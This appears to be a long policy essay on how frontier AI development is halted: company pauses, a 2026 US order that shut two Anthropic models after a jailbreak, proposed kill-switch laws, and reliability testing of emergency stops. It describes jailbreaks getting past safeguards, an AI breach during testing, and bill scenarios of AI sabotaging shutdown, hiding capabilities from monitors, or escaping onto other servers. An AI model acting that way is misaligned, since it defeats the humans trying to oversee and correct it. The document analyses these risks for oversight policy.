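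In all these cases OpenAI ordered the stop, carried it out and decided when to end it. In its announcements, it did not credit the board's safety committee with any of them. Altman, who was the target in 2023, was in charge of the company during these pauses. The pauses are good evidence that a leading AI company can stop expensive work for weeks when its managers agree to. They provide little evidence of what would happen if the managers disagreed, or if someone else gave the order.

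OpenAI is rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) linked the rewrite to the breach and to the finding about Astra. A company that rewrites a halt rule within two weeks of first invoking it deserves some suspicion, after what happened to Europe's deficit rules in 2005, but the changes so far mostly point towards more caution. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that no frontier reinforcement-learning run should continue without structured safety documentation, and said that the company was working on a framework to codify this. The new text will be stronger than the old one if it keeps a duty to halt and adds triggers for incidents such as an escape. If a general promise to pace development replaces that duty, the rule's first use will have contributed to its removal.

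### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind and withdrew it before having to keep it. The first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels and required stronger protections at each higher level. If its models needed stronger protections than Anthropic had in place, the company would pause training or delay release until it had added them.

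Anthropic's promise to pause had exceptions from the start. The 2023 policy allowed for a substantial loosening in an extreme emergency, such as a state developing AI so recklessly that it was likely to cause a catastrophe. The October 2024 version added that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI added a similar clause to its framework six months later.

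In May 2025 the policy led to stronger protections but not a pause. Anthropic could not rule out that a new model, Claude Opus 4, needed the next level of protection, so it released the model with those measures in place. About a week earlier, it had narrowed that level's security standard, which no longer covered attacks by sophisticated insiders. The change may have been sensible, since defending against one's own skilled staff is very hard. But a company can't claim that a requirement is automatic if it edits the requirement just before having to meet it.

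The third version, in February 2026, dropped the unconditional promise. TIME reported that Anthropic would now match or exceed its rivals' safety efforts, and would delay development only if its leaders thought it was ahead in the race and the risk of catastrophe was significant. The company would also publish regular reports on the risks of its models.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that nobody would benefit if Anthropic stopped training while competitors went ahead. If a careful company pauses alone, less careful ones end up at the frontier, and the careful one loses its influence over what happens next. Anthropic also argued that tests often can't clearly show whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that a single company may not be able to achieve the strongest security measures. When a hard rule depends on an unclear measurement, staff have a reason to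 interpret the results generously.

Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worried that with clear thresholds gone, danger could build up gradually without any one moment that sets off an alarm. A more basic objection is that Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, and a promise to pause is meant to bind a company when pausing has become expensive. If competition is a good enough reason to drop the promise, the promise never covered the most important case.

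This objection to Kaplan's argument is weaker if Anthropic would have broken its promise to pause anyway. In the game's terms, the threat was then empty, and a company that admits this in advance is at least being honest. But the prospect of embarrassment gave Anthropic some reason to keep the promise. Since it withdrew the promise during a quiet period, it would face much less embarrassment if it declined to pause when a serious risk arose.

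The difference between the companies became visible in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. The company pointed to a 186-page risk report. OpenAI had kept a halt rule and Anthropic had dropped one, but this may not explain why only OpenAI paused. OpenAI had just had a serious breach and had a new model that might be Critical. Anthropic's report might also have been right about its own models.

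Both companies say they would fall behind rivals if they paused alone. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes OpenAI's proposal that all the leading developers be required to show adequate safeguards at agreed thresholds before going further. Each would lose less by stopping, because its rivals would face the same requirement. The proposal leaves open the exact threshold and what a developer must do to pass. The choice of who judges the results would also matter a great deal, because labs that judged one another would, like the finance ministers of 2003, each have a reason to go easy on a rival whose vote they might need the next year.

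## The US order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026

OpenAI's managers ordered their own pauses, but in June 2026 the US government gave Anthropic an order the company did not want. Within five hours, Anthropic had switched off its two strongest models for every customer worldwide. The models returned on 1 July, after the government withdrew the order. Whether the government's stop authority collapsed on first use depends on why it withdrew the order.

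### Three days from launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that would use it to defend software. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company as saying that officials had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

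Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a *jailbreak*, a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards, and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else, and they sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models.

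The two sides disagree about what happened on Friday. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, and that Anthropic refused. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" for what followed. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the demand came without warning, and that the company had argued that other public models could do the same things. Both accounts could be true, since an official might have taken as a refusal what the company meant as an argument about evidence.

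Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time, and Anthropic had taken both models offline by 10 pm. Reports also mention a 90-minute deadline, but they differ on whether it came before the letter or with it. If it ran from the letter, Anthropic missed it by up to three hours.

### A nationality rule that cut off everyone

Lutnick wrote that Anthropic needed a licence before it exported or transferred either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter did not tell Anthropic to switch anything off, and American citizens in the United States could have kept using Fable 5 under its terms.

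Anthropic cut off everyone because it could not reliably check nationality in real time, and so could not apply the rule that narrowly. The think tank R Street pointed out that customers register with little more than an email address and can easily disguise their location. Blocking other countries would not have been enough either. The order also covered foreign residents of the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, because US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country.

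Lutnick apparently wanted both models offline. A US official said in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called Lutnick that night after realising the models would have to go offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal. On that account, Lutnick used a power over foreigners to get a complete shutdown, which worked because the executor could not tell foreigners from Americans.

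A company that verified its customers' nationality could comply with the next such letter by cutting off only foreign nationals. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, already advised businesses to identify which of their users were foreign nationals. Such a narrow stop would make little sense if the danger is a model's skill at hacking, because American criminals could still use the model.

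The order's wording also made the repair harder. It barred foreign employees from using the models, and Rozenshtein noted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that they might include some of the researchers needed to fix the fault. Lutnick exempted them two weeks later.

### The legal basis

Lutnick relied on two powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it notify a company, through an "is informed" letter, that certain exports now need a licence because they might reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. These letters take effect immediately, without public consultation.

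Many lawyers doubted that either power covered this case. A person who asks Fable 5 a question receives an answer, but the model stays on the company's servers. The department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. CM Trade Law (2026) reported that in January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which implies that most members thought the department could not already do so. The regulation also concerns particular countries, but Lutnick's order covered foreigners from every country.

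The government could reply that access amounts to a release of the technology, because a rival can train its own model on enough of Fable's answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers this argument and finds it a stretch, since the department itself has said that potential access alone does not count as a release. Rozenshtein called the government's authority plausible, partly because some of a model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might themselves be controlled technology.

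Anthropic disputed the order but obeyed it. The company faced possible criminal penalties and had a share sale coming up, so it could hardly have left the models on to test the law.

### Eighteen days of pressure and repairs

On Sunday 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. A European Commission spokesman said that such measures should not discriminate against partners. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick to ask for his evidence, his criteria for lifting the order and the name of whoever would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a US company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

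Anthropic's engineers were meanwhile in Washington. Herrera and Nolan reported that the talks had reached an impasse by 16 June. The US official who spoke to Axios said that Anthropic had wanted to prove it had already resolved everything, but that the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found its changes inadequate. CAISI tests AI models for the Commerce Department. Anthropic made further fixes, and the heads of the agencies gradually approved them.

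The main fix was a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that checks users' requests and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic said the classifier stopped the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return for a list of approved organisations, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Officials could vet the organisations on a list but not the general public, which may explain why the model with fewer safeguards came back first.

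Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had promised to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. It also publicly offered officials computing power for their tests and earlier access to new models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

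### Did the order collapse?

A stop authority collapses when the reaction to a stop soon ends it, before the reason for the stop has been addressed. This stop lasted only eighteen days, but that was long enough to build and test a repair. If the jailbreak was the reason for the order, the stop lasted as long as it needed to.

The best evidence that the stop worked is that officials rejected Anthropic's first repairs. A government looking for an excuse to retreat would probably have accepted them. The models also came back in stages, and Anthropic made most of the visible concessions. In Axios' *Lutnick* (2026), Lutnick said in September, "They've done what we asked." Anthropic seems to have given way first, whereas in a collapse the government would have.

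The repair may have achieved little, which supports the other reading. Anthropic tried the exploit from Amazon's report on eight other models, and all of them could reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly old model, and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. If the exploit was the danger, anyone could have got it from another model throughout the shutdown. Anthropic also says that CAISI judged both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". That judgment is hard to reconcile with a recall, though Anthropic is not a neutral source for it.

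Pressure also came from allies who had complained, members of Congress who were asking questions and a customer who was in court. Rozenshtein wrote three days into the shutdown that the government wanted a quick end because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. The official reasons stayed vague. Lutnick's first letter mentioned foreign military intelligence but no jailbreak. In his letter of 26 June he found that appropriate safeguards against "diversion risks" were now in place, but Axios could not establish how Anthropic had addressed the concerns.

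Much of this evidence suggests that the order was unjustified, but that doesn't show that pressure ended it. If the experts at CAISI and the NSA concluded that the danger was small, their finding removed the reason for the stop, even if nobody wanted to announce it. Anthropic's comparison also covered only what Amazon had found. Sacks described the jailbreak as making a cyberweapon operable, and a bypass that exposes a minor bug might later expose something worse. According to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute had reported "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that no tester had yet found one.

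Alternatively, the government may have cared less about the jailbreak than about Anthropic's attitude. The company was already fighting the Pentagon over military uses of its models, and the NSA had reportedly wanted emergency controls before Fable 5 came out, after Anthropic widened access to an earlier Mythos model. The official who spoke to Axios said Anthropic eventually understood it needed to be on the same side as the government. Lutnick said in September that the company was "back on the right side". If so, the stop succeeded as a way to discipline a company, but it is poor evidence of how the power would work when the only issue is a dangerous model.

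The stop probably did not collapse. It lasted long enough for a repair, and no public evidence shows that officials lifted it against their own experts' advice. But much of what is known about the government's side comes from an anonymous official, and nearly everything known about the safeguards comes from Anthropic.

Dated test results from CAISI and the NSA would be the best evidence of whether the order worked or was lifted under pressure. If they show a clear failure in mid-June and a pass against the same standard two weeks later, the order worked. If the agencies had no standard, or Lutnick decided to lift the order before they had finished, pressure is the better explanation. It would also help to know whether anyone tried the same bypass on other companies' models, and how the government responded to the results. The four members of Congress asked Lutnick about most of this in June.

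### How customers coped

The outage came three days after the launch, so few businesses can have depended on the models yet. Anthropic's other models stayed available, and customers could send their work to Claude Opus 4.8, the obvious substitute. Greenberg Traurig warned customers to check first that their own policies and contracts allowed the switch, and to look for software that might still be calling the disabled models automatically.

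Some customers reported harm. Legion told the court that each day of the order disrupted its product and operations, according to Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic's Fable*, but Legion wants an injunction and so has good reason to stress the damage. The British MP Tom Tugendhat said that dozens of hospitals and companies had lost access overnight in the middle of vital research. There seem to be no public figures on how many customers switched models or what it cost them.

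Contracts did little to help customers. Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion, observed that suppliers usually give credits for short outages and that customers can leave after long ones, but that 18 days fell between the two. When Fable 5 returned, a classifier blocked harmless coding requests more often than before.

The models were so new that the episode is weak evidence of what would happen if a model that businesses had used for a year were shut down. The disruption would be much worse, and the reaction presumably would be too.

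### The power after its first use

No court ruled on the order. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* records that Legion dropped its lawsuit once access returned. The government therefore kept the power without having to defend it. Spencer Fane's lawyers pointed out that Lutnick's final letter set no criteria for using the power again and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

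In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". He said that the June letter was based on the government's evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call, and that it had not needed a review by other departments. S&P Global (2026) reports that members of both parties criticised the bureau's approach. Kessler expected more rules on the release of frontier models but doubted that more regulation "equates to more national security".

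The threat may already have influenced OpenAI. On 26 June, with Fable 5 still offline, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports Altman's complaint that this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal", but OpenAI complied without receiving a letter like Lutnick's. It had just seen the government, the holder in the earlier game, stand firm. OpenAI might have agreed anyway, since an executive order of 2 June had already invited developers to show the government new models before release. That order expressly ruled out compulsory licensing, but ten days later Lutnick imposed a licence on Anthropic.

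No second order of this kind appears to have become public. Using the power once may have reduced its reach abroad, because some European politicians called it a "kill switch" and urged their countries to rely on European models, which the US government could not turn off as easily.

Anthropic said in its statement on the night of the shutdown that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law, and that this order had not followed such a process. Until Congress passes a law creating that process, the next company to get a letter like Lutnick's can obey it or ask a judge whether using a chatbot counts as an export. If the judge rules that it does not, the government will lose the power over ordinary users that it used in June.

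## Emergency shutdown laws that have not yet been used

Lutnick stopped two models with export rules that Congress had written for other purposes. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) sums up Rozenshtein's complaint that the United States has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for using it. Several politicians and one AI company have since proposed rules. By early December 2026, none of the American bills had become law. The European Union had gained the power to withdraw AI models four months earlier but had apparently not used it.

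A clear statute would settle some arguments before anyone gives an order. The company would know what the government may do and where to appeal, and an official under pressure could point to a procedure set by Congress. Whether the first order lasted would still depend on details that get little attention, such as who may cancel it and whether it stays in force during an appeal.

### Who would give the order

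The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would give emergency shutdown power to the Secretary of Homeland Security. The Secretary would act through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected as their caucus chair, wants it passed before the current Congress ends, because its sponsors would otherwise have to start again in January.

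Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States, but would let the company decide when to use it. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reported that Kennedy tried on 16 September to fast-track the bill by unanimous consent, which any senator can block, and Rand Paul objected. The bill, apparently S. 5417, can still go through the ordinary process. Representative Tom Kean Jr. introduced a House bill with the same name on 24 September, according to Targeted News Service.

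Kennedy's approach would help a company that wants to stop its model but can't. OpenAI's automatic stop failed in September 2026, so this problem is real. But governments mostly want a stop authority for companies that won't stop voluntarily, and Kennedy's approach would do nothing about them.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an executive order on 18 September to speed up independent oversight and "advance the creation of an AI kill switch". A governor's order mainly directs state agencies, so California would probably need a new law before it could order a private company to shut down a model. Congress might also limit state powers. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a separate House bill on overseeing frontier AI, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Kill switches are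 not on that list, but a state that receives no incident reports would struggle to know when to use one. One of the bill's sponsors has since outlined a version that would keep stricter state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further in September with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not passed either. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI, temporarily pause advanced AI development and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Congress itself would order the stop, without waiting for an incident. Opponents would need a new law to lift the ban, which makes a reversal within days unlikely, but a hostile administration could enforce it badly.

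Anthropic has put forward two proposals. In November, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed that the government should be able to block risky training. It also called for a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model is used to help build the next one. The essay leaves the legal details open. A month earlier, Politico had published a confidential bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. Under that draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the clause on state laws, but not the one on courts.

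A company that might be the target of these powers has an interest in a high standard of proof, but going to a judge first also has an advantage. If a court has already examined the evidence, a minister cannot easily drop the order after a few angry phone calls, and the company cannot say that nobody considered its side. Court review need not be slow, since federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours. The difficulty is proving that a catastrophe is "imminent", because a model that can hide what it is doing may leave the government with only suspicions. Those would be a good reason to stop the model for a week, but they are weak evidence of an imminent catastrophe.

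### What would count as an incident

Lieu's published text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), dated ten days before he introduced it, lets the Secretary act after any of these "covered incidents":

- someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
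- the system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The last ground is very broad. It requires no damage, and its examples include a system changing its own safety restrictions without permission or disobeying an instruction in a "high-stakes context". A Secretary who wanted to stop a widely used model could probably find something that qualified.

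The grounds are otherwise narrow. The emergency power applies only after an incident has occurred, not when one is merely likely. For a "credible risk", officials writing the bill's detailed rules would have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model down. The grounds also exclude misuse of a model that is working as designed. A jailbreak like the one behind the June order would therefore not qualify on its own, so the bill would not have authorised the only government shutdown so far.

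The bill also excludes incidents during "structured testing". Broadband Breakfast points out that the Hugging Face breach began in such a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released, while the bill covers systems offered to outsiders. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, and Lieu's office presumably wants it to cover similar breaches. Lawyers could argue that an attack on another company's servers is no longer part of a test, but Lieu and Moran could settle the point by adding one sentence to the bill.

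The bill may also fail to cover new models. It applies to an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if its operator earned at least $500 million from that technology in the previous calendar year. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. If officials counted revenue model by model, they would have no power over a new model until the following January, and so would miss its first months, when the least is known about it. Counting revenue from all of a company's models together would solve this. CISA would have to update the definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

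### How long the order would stand

Once the Secretary gave an order, the company would have to carry it out "as soon as practicable", tell users how it affected them and preserve the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. CISA would then audit or inspect the company to check that it had complied. The Secretary could order anything from suspending one account to shutting down the whole system, as long as the action was proportionate. This flexibility should help a first order survive, because fewer people would have a reason to fight a narrow stop.

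The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force during the review. The Secretary would then have five days to answer, and a failure to answer would count as a refusal. The company could also petition a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill sets no deadline for the court to rule. It also sets no standard of proof for the Secretary's decision, so judges would presumably apply the ordinary rules for reviewing officials' decisions. They could normally suspend the order while they considered the case.

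The appeal process is fairly favourable to a stop. The weak point is that the Secretary could cancel the order at any time without showing that anyone had fixed the problem. The bill would require a report to Congress on why the Secretary gave the order, but not on why the Secretary lifted it. It also sets no expiry date for the order. If enough customers complained to the president on the first morning, the president could tell the Secretary to end the stop by the afternoon. A short amendment could make this harder by requiring a published finding that the company had removed the danger or that the danger had never existed.

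The fines for defying an emergency order are large, at up to $20 million a day or $7.3 billion a year, though perhaps not for the largest companies. A company that earned more than that from a model would lose more revenue by obeying the order than it would pay in fines for refusing. But the Attorney General could also ask a court to enforce the order, and the court could make defiance much more expensive.

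A less noticed clause excuses a violation caused by a "technical defect" if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This could mean that a company whose kill switch fails during an emergency owes no fine if it repairs the switch within that time, though the clause is sensible for lesser violations such as a late form. The bill would require companies to "maintain a technical capability" to shut down, but not to rehearse using it. CISA could require rehearsals in its rules. Otherwise, officials might not learn whether the switch works until they need it.

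The EU AI Act already allows the European Commission to "request" that the provider of a general-purpose AI model restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. But a provider that ignores the request can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. A company with a turnover of €10 billion would risk a fine of €300 million. The maximum American fine would reach that amount in just over two weeks.

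Before deciding, the Commission can test a model and open a "structured dialogue" with the company. It can demand safeguards against a systemic risk (one that could do large-scale harm across the Union) only if its own evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern". But the clause on withdrawal and recall has no such threshold, so those measures only have to meet the general requirement of being "necessary and appropriate".

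| | AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | EU AI Act (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security | European Commission |
| What they must establish | That a listed incident has occurred; no stated standard of proof | That the measure is "necessary and appropriate" |
| How narrow the stop can be | One account, one use or the whole system | A restriction, a withdrawal or a recall, within the EU |
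| Speed of appeal | Secretary answers within five days; no deadline for the court | No deadline for the court |
| Whether the stop stands during an appeal | Yes, unless the court suspends it | Yes, unless the court suspends it |
| Who can cancel it | The Secretary or the court | The Commission or the court |
| Whether companies must rehearse it | No | No |

Both systems let the body that ordered the stop call it off. In Europe that body is the Commission, which has some history of leniency. In 2016 it recommended that ministers cancel Spain's and Portugal's deficit fines. A recall would also affect only the European market, so a company could keep earning money elsewhere while it contested the recall, and the complaints would come from European customers.

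### The War Powers Resolution

Congress has passed an emergency shutdown law before, the War Powers Resolution, and its results should worry anyone drafting another. Congress enacted it in 1973, over President Nixon's veto, to keep presidents from fighting long wars without its permission. A president who sends forces into "hostilities" must report to Congress within 48 hours. If Congress has not authorised the operation within 60 days of the report's due date, the president must end it, with up to 30 more days to withdraw the troops safely. Congress also gave itself a legislative veto, which let a majority in each chamber order the forces home at any time.

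The legislative veto in the War Powers Resolution lasted ten years. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot change people's legal rights by a vote that bypasses the president. The case concerned immigration, but most lawyers accept that its reasoning also invalidated the War Powers veto. Congress can still vote to end a war, but the president can veto the measure, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both chambers. In 2019 both chambers voted to end American involvement in the war in Yemen. President Trump vetoed the resolution, and 53 senators voted to override him, well short of two-thirds.

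That left the 60-day clock, which was supposed to run without anyone's consent. In practice it starts only if people agree that there are hostilities, and presidents have usually worded their reports to avoid conceding that there are. In the law's first four decades, only one report cited the clause that starts the clock. President Ford sent it in 1975, after the fighting to rescue a captured merchant ship had ended.

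The dispute became open in 2011. President Obama reported to Congress on 21 March that American forces had begun striking Libya, so the 60-day limit expired on 20 May. American aircraft and drones were still taking part in the bombing in June, when the administration argued that the operation did not amount to "hostilities". Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, told senators that the mission, the risk to American troops, the chance of escalation and the military means were all limited. According to press reports, senior lawyers at the Pentagon and the Justice Department had disagreed, and Obama sided with Koh. On 24 June the House voted against authorising the war and against cutting off most of its funding. NATO's campaign ended on 31 October, more than five months after the deadline.

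Koh's argument had some basis, because Congress had never defined "hostilities" and earlier administrations had also read the word narrowly. The law may work better than this history suggests, since presidents may keep some operations short or small to avoid a dispute over the time limit, though nobody can count how many. But in the clearest test, the administration that the law was supposed to stop got to interpret the word that triggered the stop, and Congress could not agree on a response.

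"Covered incident" in the AI Kill Switch Act could be read narrowly to avoid a shutdown, as "hostilities" was in 2011. A company would have to report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, so it would be the first to decide whether one had happened. If it did not want a shutdown, it could call the event structured testing or say that a user had intended the result. The Secretary could subpoena documents and decide against the company, and so would be in a stronger position than Congress was in 2011. It would be harder to get a shutdown if the company and the Secretary both preferred to do nothing, because the bill lets nobody else order one. Under *Chadha*, Congress could not give itself the power to impose or cancel an order by a quick vote. It would have to pass another law, which the president could veto.

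### The case against a government switch

The most common fear is political misuse. Stan (2026) pointed out in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models* that the current administration would decide when to shut down a model. That administration was already in court with one of the leading developers. A broad definition of loss of control makes misuse easier, because large models misbehave often enough that a Secretary could overlook one company's incidents and act on another's, and each order would look lawful on its own.

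Lieu answers that the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models, according to Roll Call. The June order partly supports his argument, because officials used a power with vaguer grounds and no set appeal. A statute that listed the incidents and let companies go to court would be an improvement. But the bill would not repeal the export-control power, so an administration that disliked the bill's limits could go back to using letters like Lutnick's. The objection would be much weaker if Congress made the new procedure the only way to shut down a model for safety reasons.

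Officials could also make an honest mistake. They would have to act quickly, probably on evidence that came largely from the company, and a wrong order could stand for a week before the Secretary had to answer. The bill offers no compensation to a wrongly stopped company, but the company would have to preserve the model, so it could switch it back on afterwards. Whether that makes a mistake tolerable depends mostly on who was using the model at the time.

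When Rand Paul blocked Kennedy's bill, he asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and warned that an open-ended mandate could reach AI throughout the economy. The AI Kill Switch Act partly addresses these concerns. Its cost and revenue thresholds exclude most software, and officials writing the rules would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and ways of moving users to a backup or an earlier version. But a hospital's prescription software might run on a model that meets both thresholds, and the bill doesn't require the hospital to have a backup.

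Dependence on AI would also decide much of the politics of a shutdown. Klaassen and Frazier cite a September poll in which half of American adults said that AI development should be paused. A Secretary might not be able to rely on that support, because people may feel differently when the tool they use at work stops. Complaints from hospitals would probably be the strongest pressure to end the shutdown early, and the hardest to ignore in good conscience.

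The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) attributed the bill to science-fiction scenarios. Its claim that a kill switch would cause doomsday deserves some thought, even from people who find it overblown. A mechanism that can turn off a model everywhere would be a tempting target for a hostile state. If hospitals and power companies came to depend on the model, an attacker who got control of the switch could do real damage with it alone. This risk is a reason to guard the switch closely and to offer narrower stops. It is a weaker reason to have no switch, since companies already need some way to turn their models off.

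The remaining objection is that officials don't know enough. Paul proposed that a bipartisan committee first study superintelligent AI and possible safeguards, and Kennedy replied that another study could mean more delay. According to Feldgoise and colleagues, an official responding to an incident would have to find out where it is coming from, which intervention would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that intervention and how to check that it worked. Blocking a few addresses or accounts might stop a criminal using a commercial model. Stopping an AI agent that had escaped without its developer noticing could require several companies to act together.

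The AI Kill Switch Act handles the first of those cases much better than the second. The Secretary's order goes to the company that operates the model and sells access to it. If a copy were running on rented servers elsewhere, a cloud provider or network operator might be the one able to disconnect it, and the bill gives the Secretary no clear power over either unless it also meets the definition of a covered company. Congress could extend the order to anyone who controls the relevant machines, but that would make many more businesses subject to the Secretary's orders, which is what critics who warned of political misuse were worried about.

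## Whether the switch works when it is pressed

Companies could obey the AI Kill Switch Act without testing their shutdown switches, and an untested switch may be broken. Pressing a broken switch produces a failure on demand, as with the rusted main switch in the solvent factory. Unlike in a collapse, the activity stops too late or not at all, even if everyone involved wants it to stop.

Pressure on the board and a rusted switch need different remedies. The board can prepare its evidence and brief its allies in case a minister wants the factory open, and it can grease the switch, but neither remedy solves the other problem.

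It can be hard for outsiders to tell which problem occurred. When OpenAI's training run continued after the alert in September 2026, they could not have known whether the mechanism had failed or the staff had decided to let the run go on. A bad switch can also make a collapse more likely, because a shutdown that takes three days instead of a minute gives its opponents time to organise.

### Faults that nobody notices

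Most emergency stops do nothing while all is well, so a broken one looks the same as a working one. Similarly, a fire pump in a basement can seize up in March without anyone knowing until there is a fire in November. Brakes are different because drivers test them on every trip, so they usually notice when the brakes begin to wear out.

Engineers look for such faults with a *proof test*, a periodic test of a mechanism that people rarely use. Suppose hidden faults appear at a rate of λ per year, and someone tests the mechanism every T years and repairs whatever the test finds. A fault can appear at any point between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. The average probability of failure on demand is therefore about

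λ × T / 2

If a device develops 0.1 hidden faults a year, or one a decade, and gets a complete test every year, it will fail about 5 percent of the time when someone needs it (0.1 × 1 / 2 = 0.05). The approximation is good as long as the fault rate times the test interval, λ × T, is small.

This assumes that the test finds every fault. A complete test often means stopping the plant, so people settle for quicker tests with lower *test coverage*, the share of possible hidden faults that a test would reveal. Suppose the owner of the same device runs a monthly test that covers 70 percent of faults and keeps the device for five years. The faults that the test can find appear at a rate of 0.07 a year and last about two weeks on average, so they add only 0.07 × (1/12) / 2, or 0.3 percent. The others appear at a rate of 0.03 a year and stay until someone replaces the device, so they add 0.03 × 5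 / 2, or 7.5 percent. The total is about 7.8 percent, so the device is less reliable with twelve partial tests a year than with one complete test.

| Tests over five years | Average probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| Complete test every year | 5.0% |
| 70% test every month | 7.8% |
| 70% test every day | 7.5% |
| 90% test every month | 2.9% |
| 70% test every month and a complete test every year | 1.8% |

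Running a test that covers 70 percent of faults daily instead of monthly barely reduces the risk, because almost all the risk comes from faults the test cannot find. Raising its coverage to 90 percent reduces the risk much more, so coverage can matter more than frequency.

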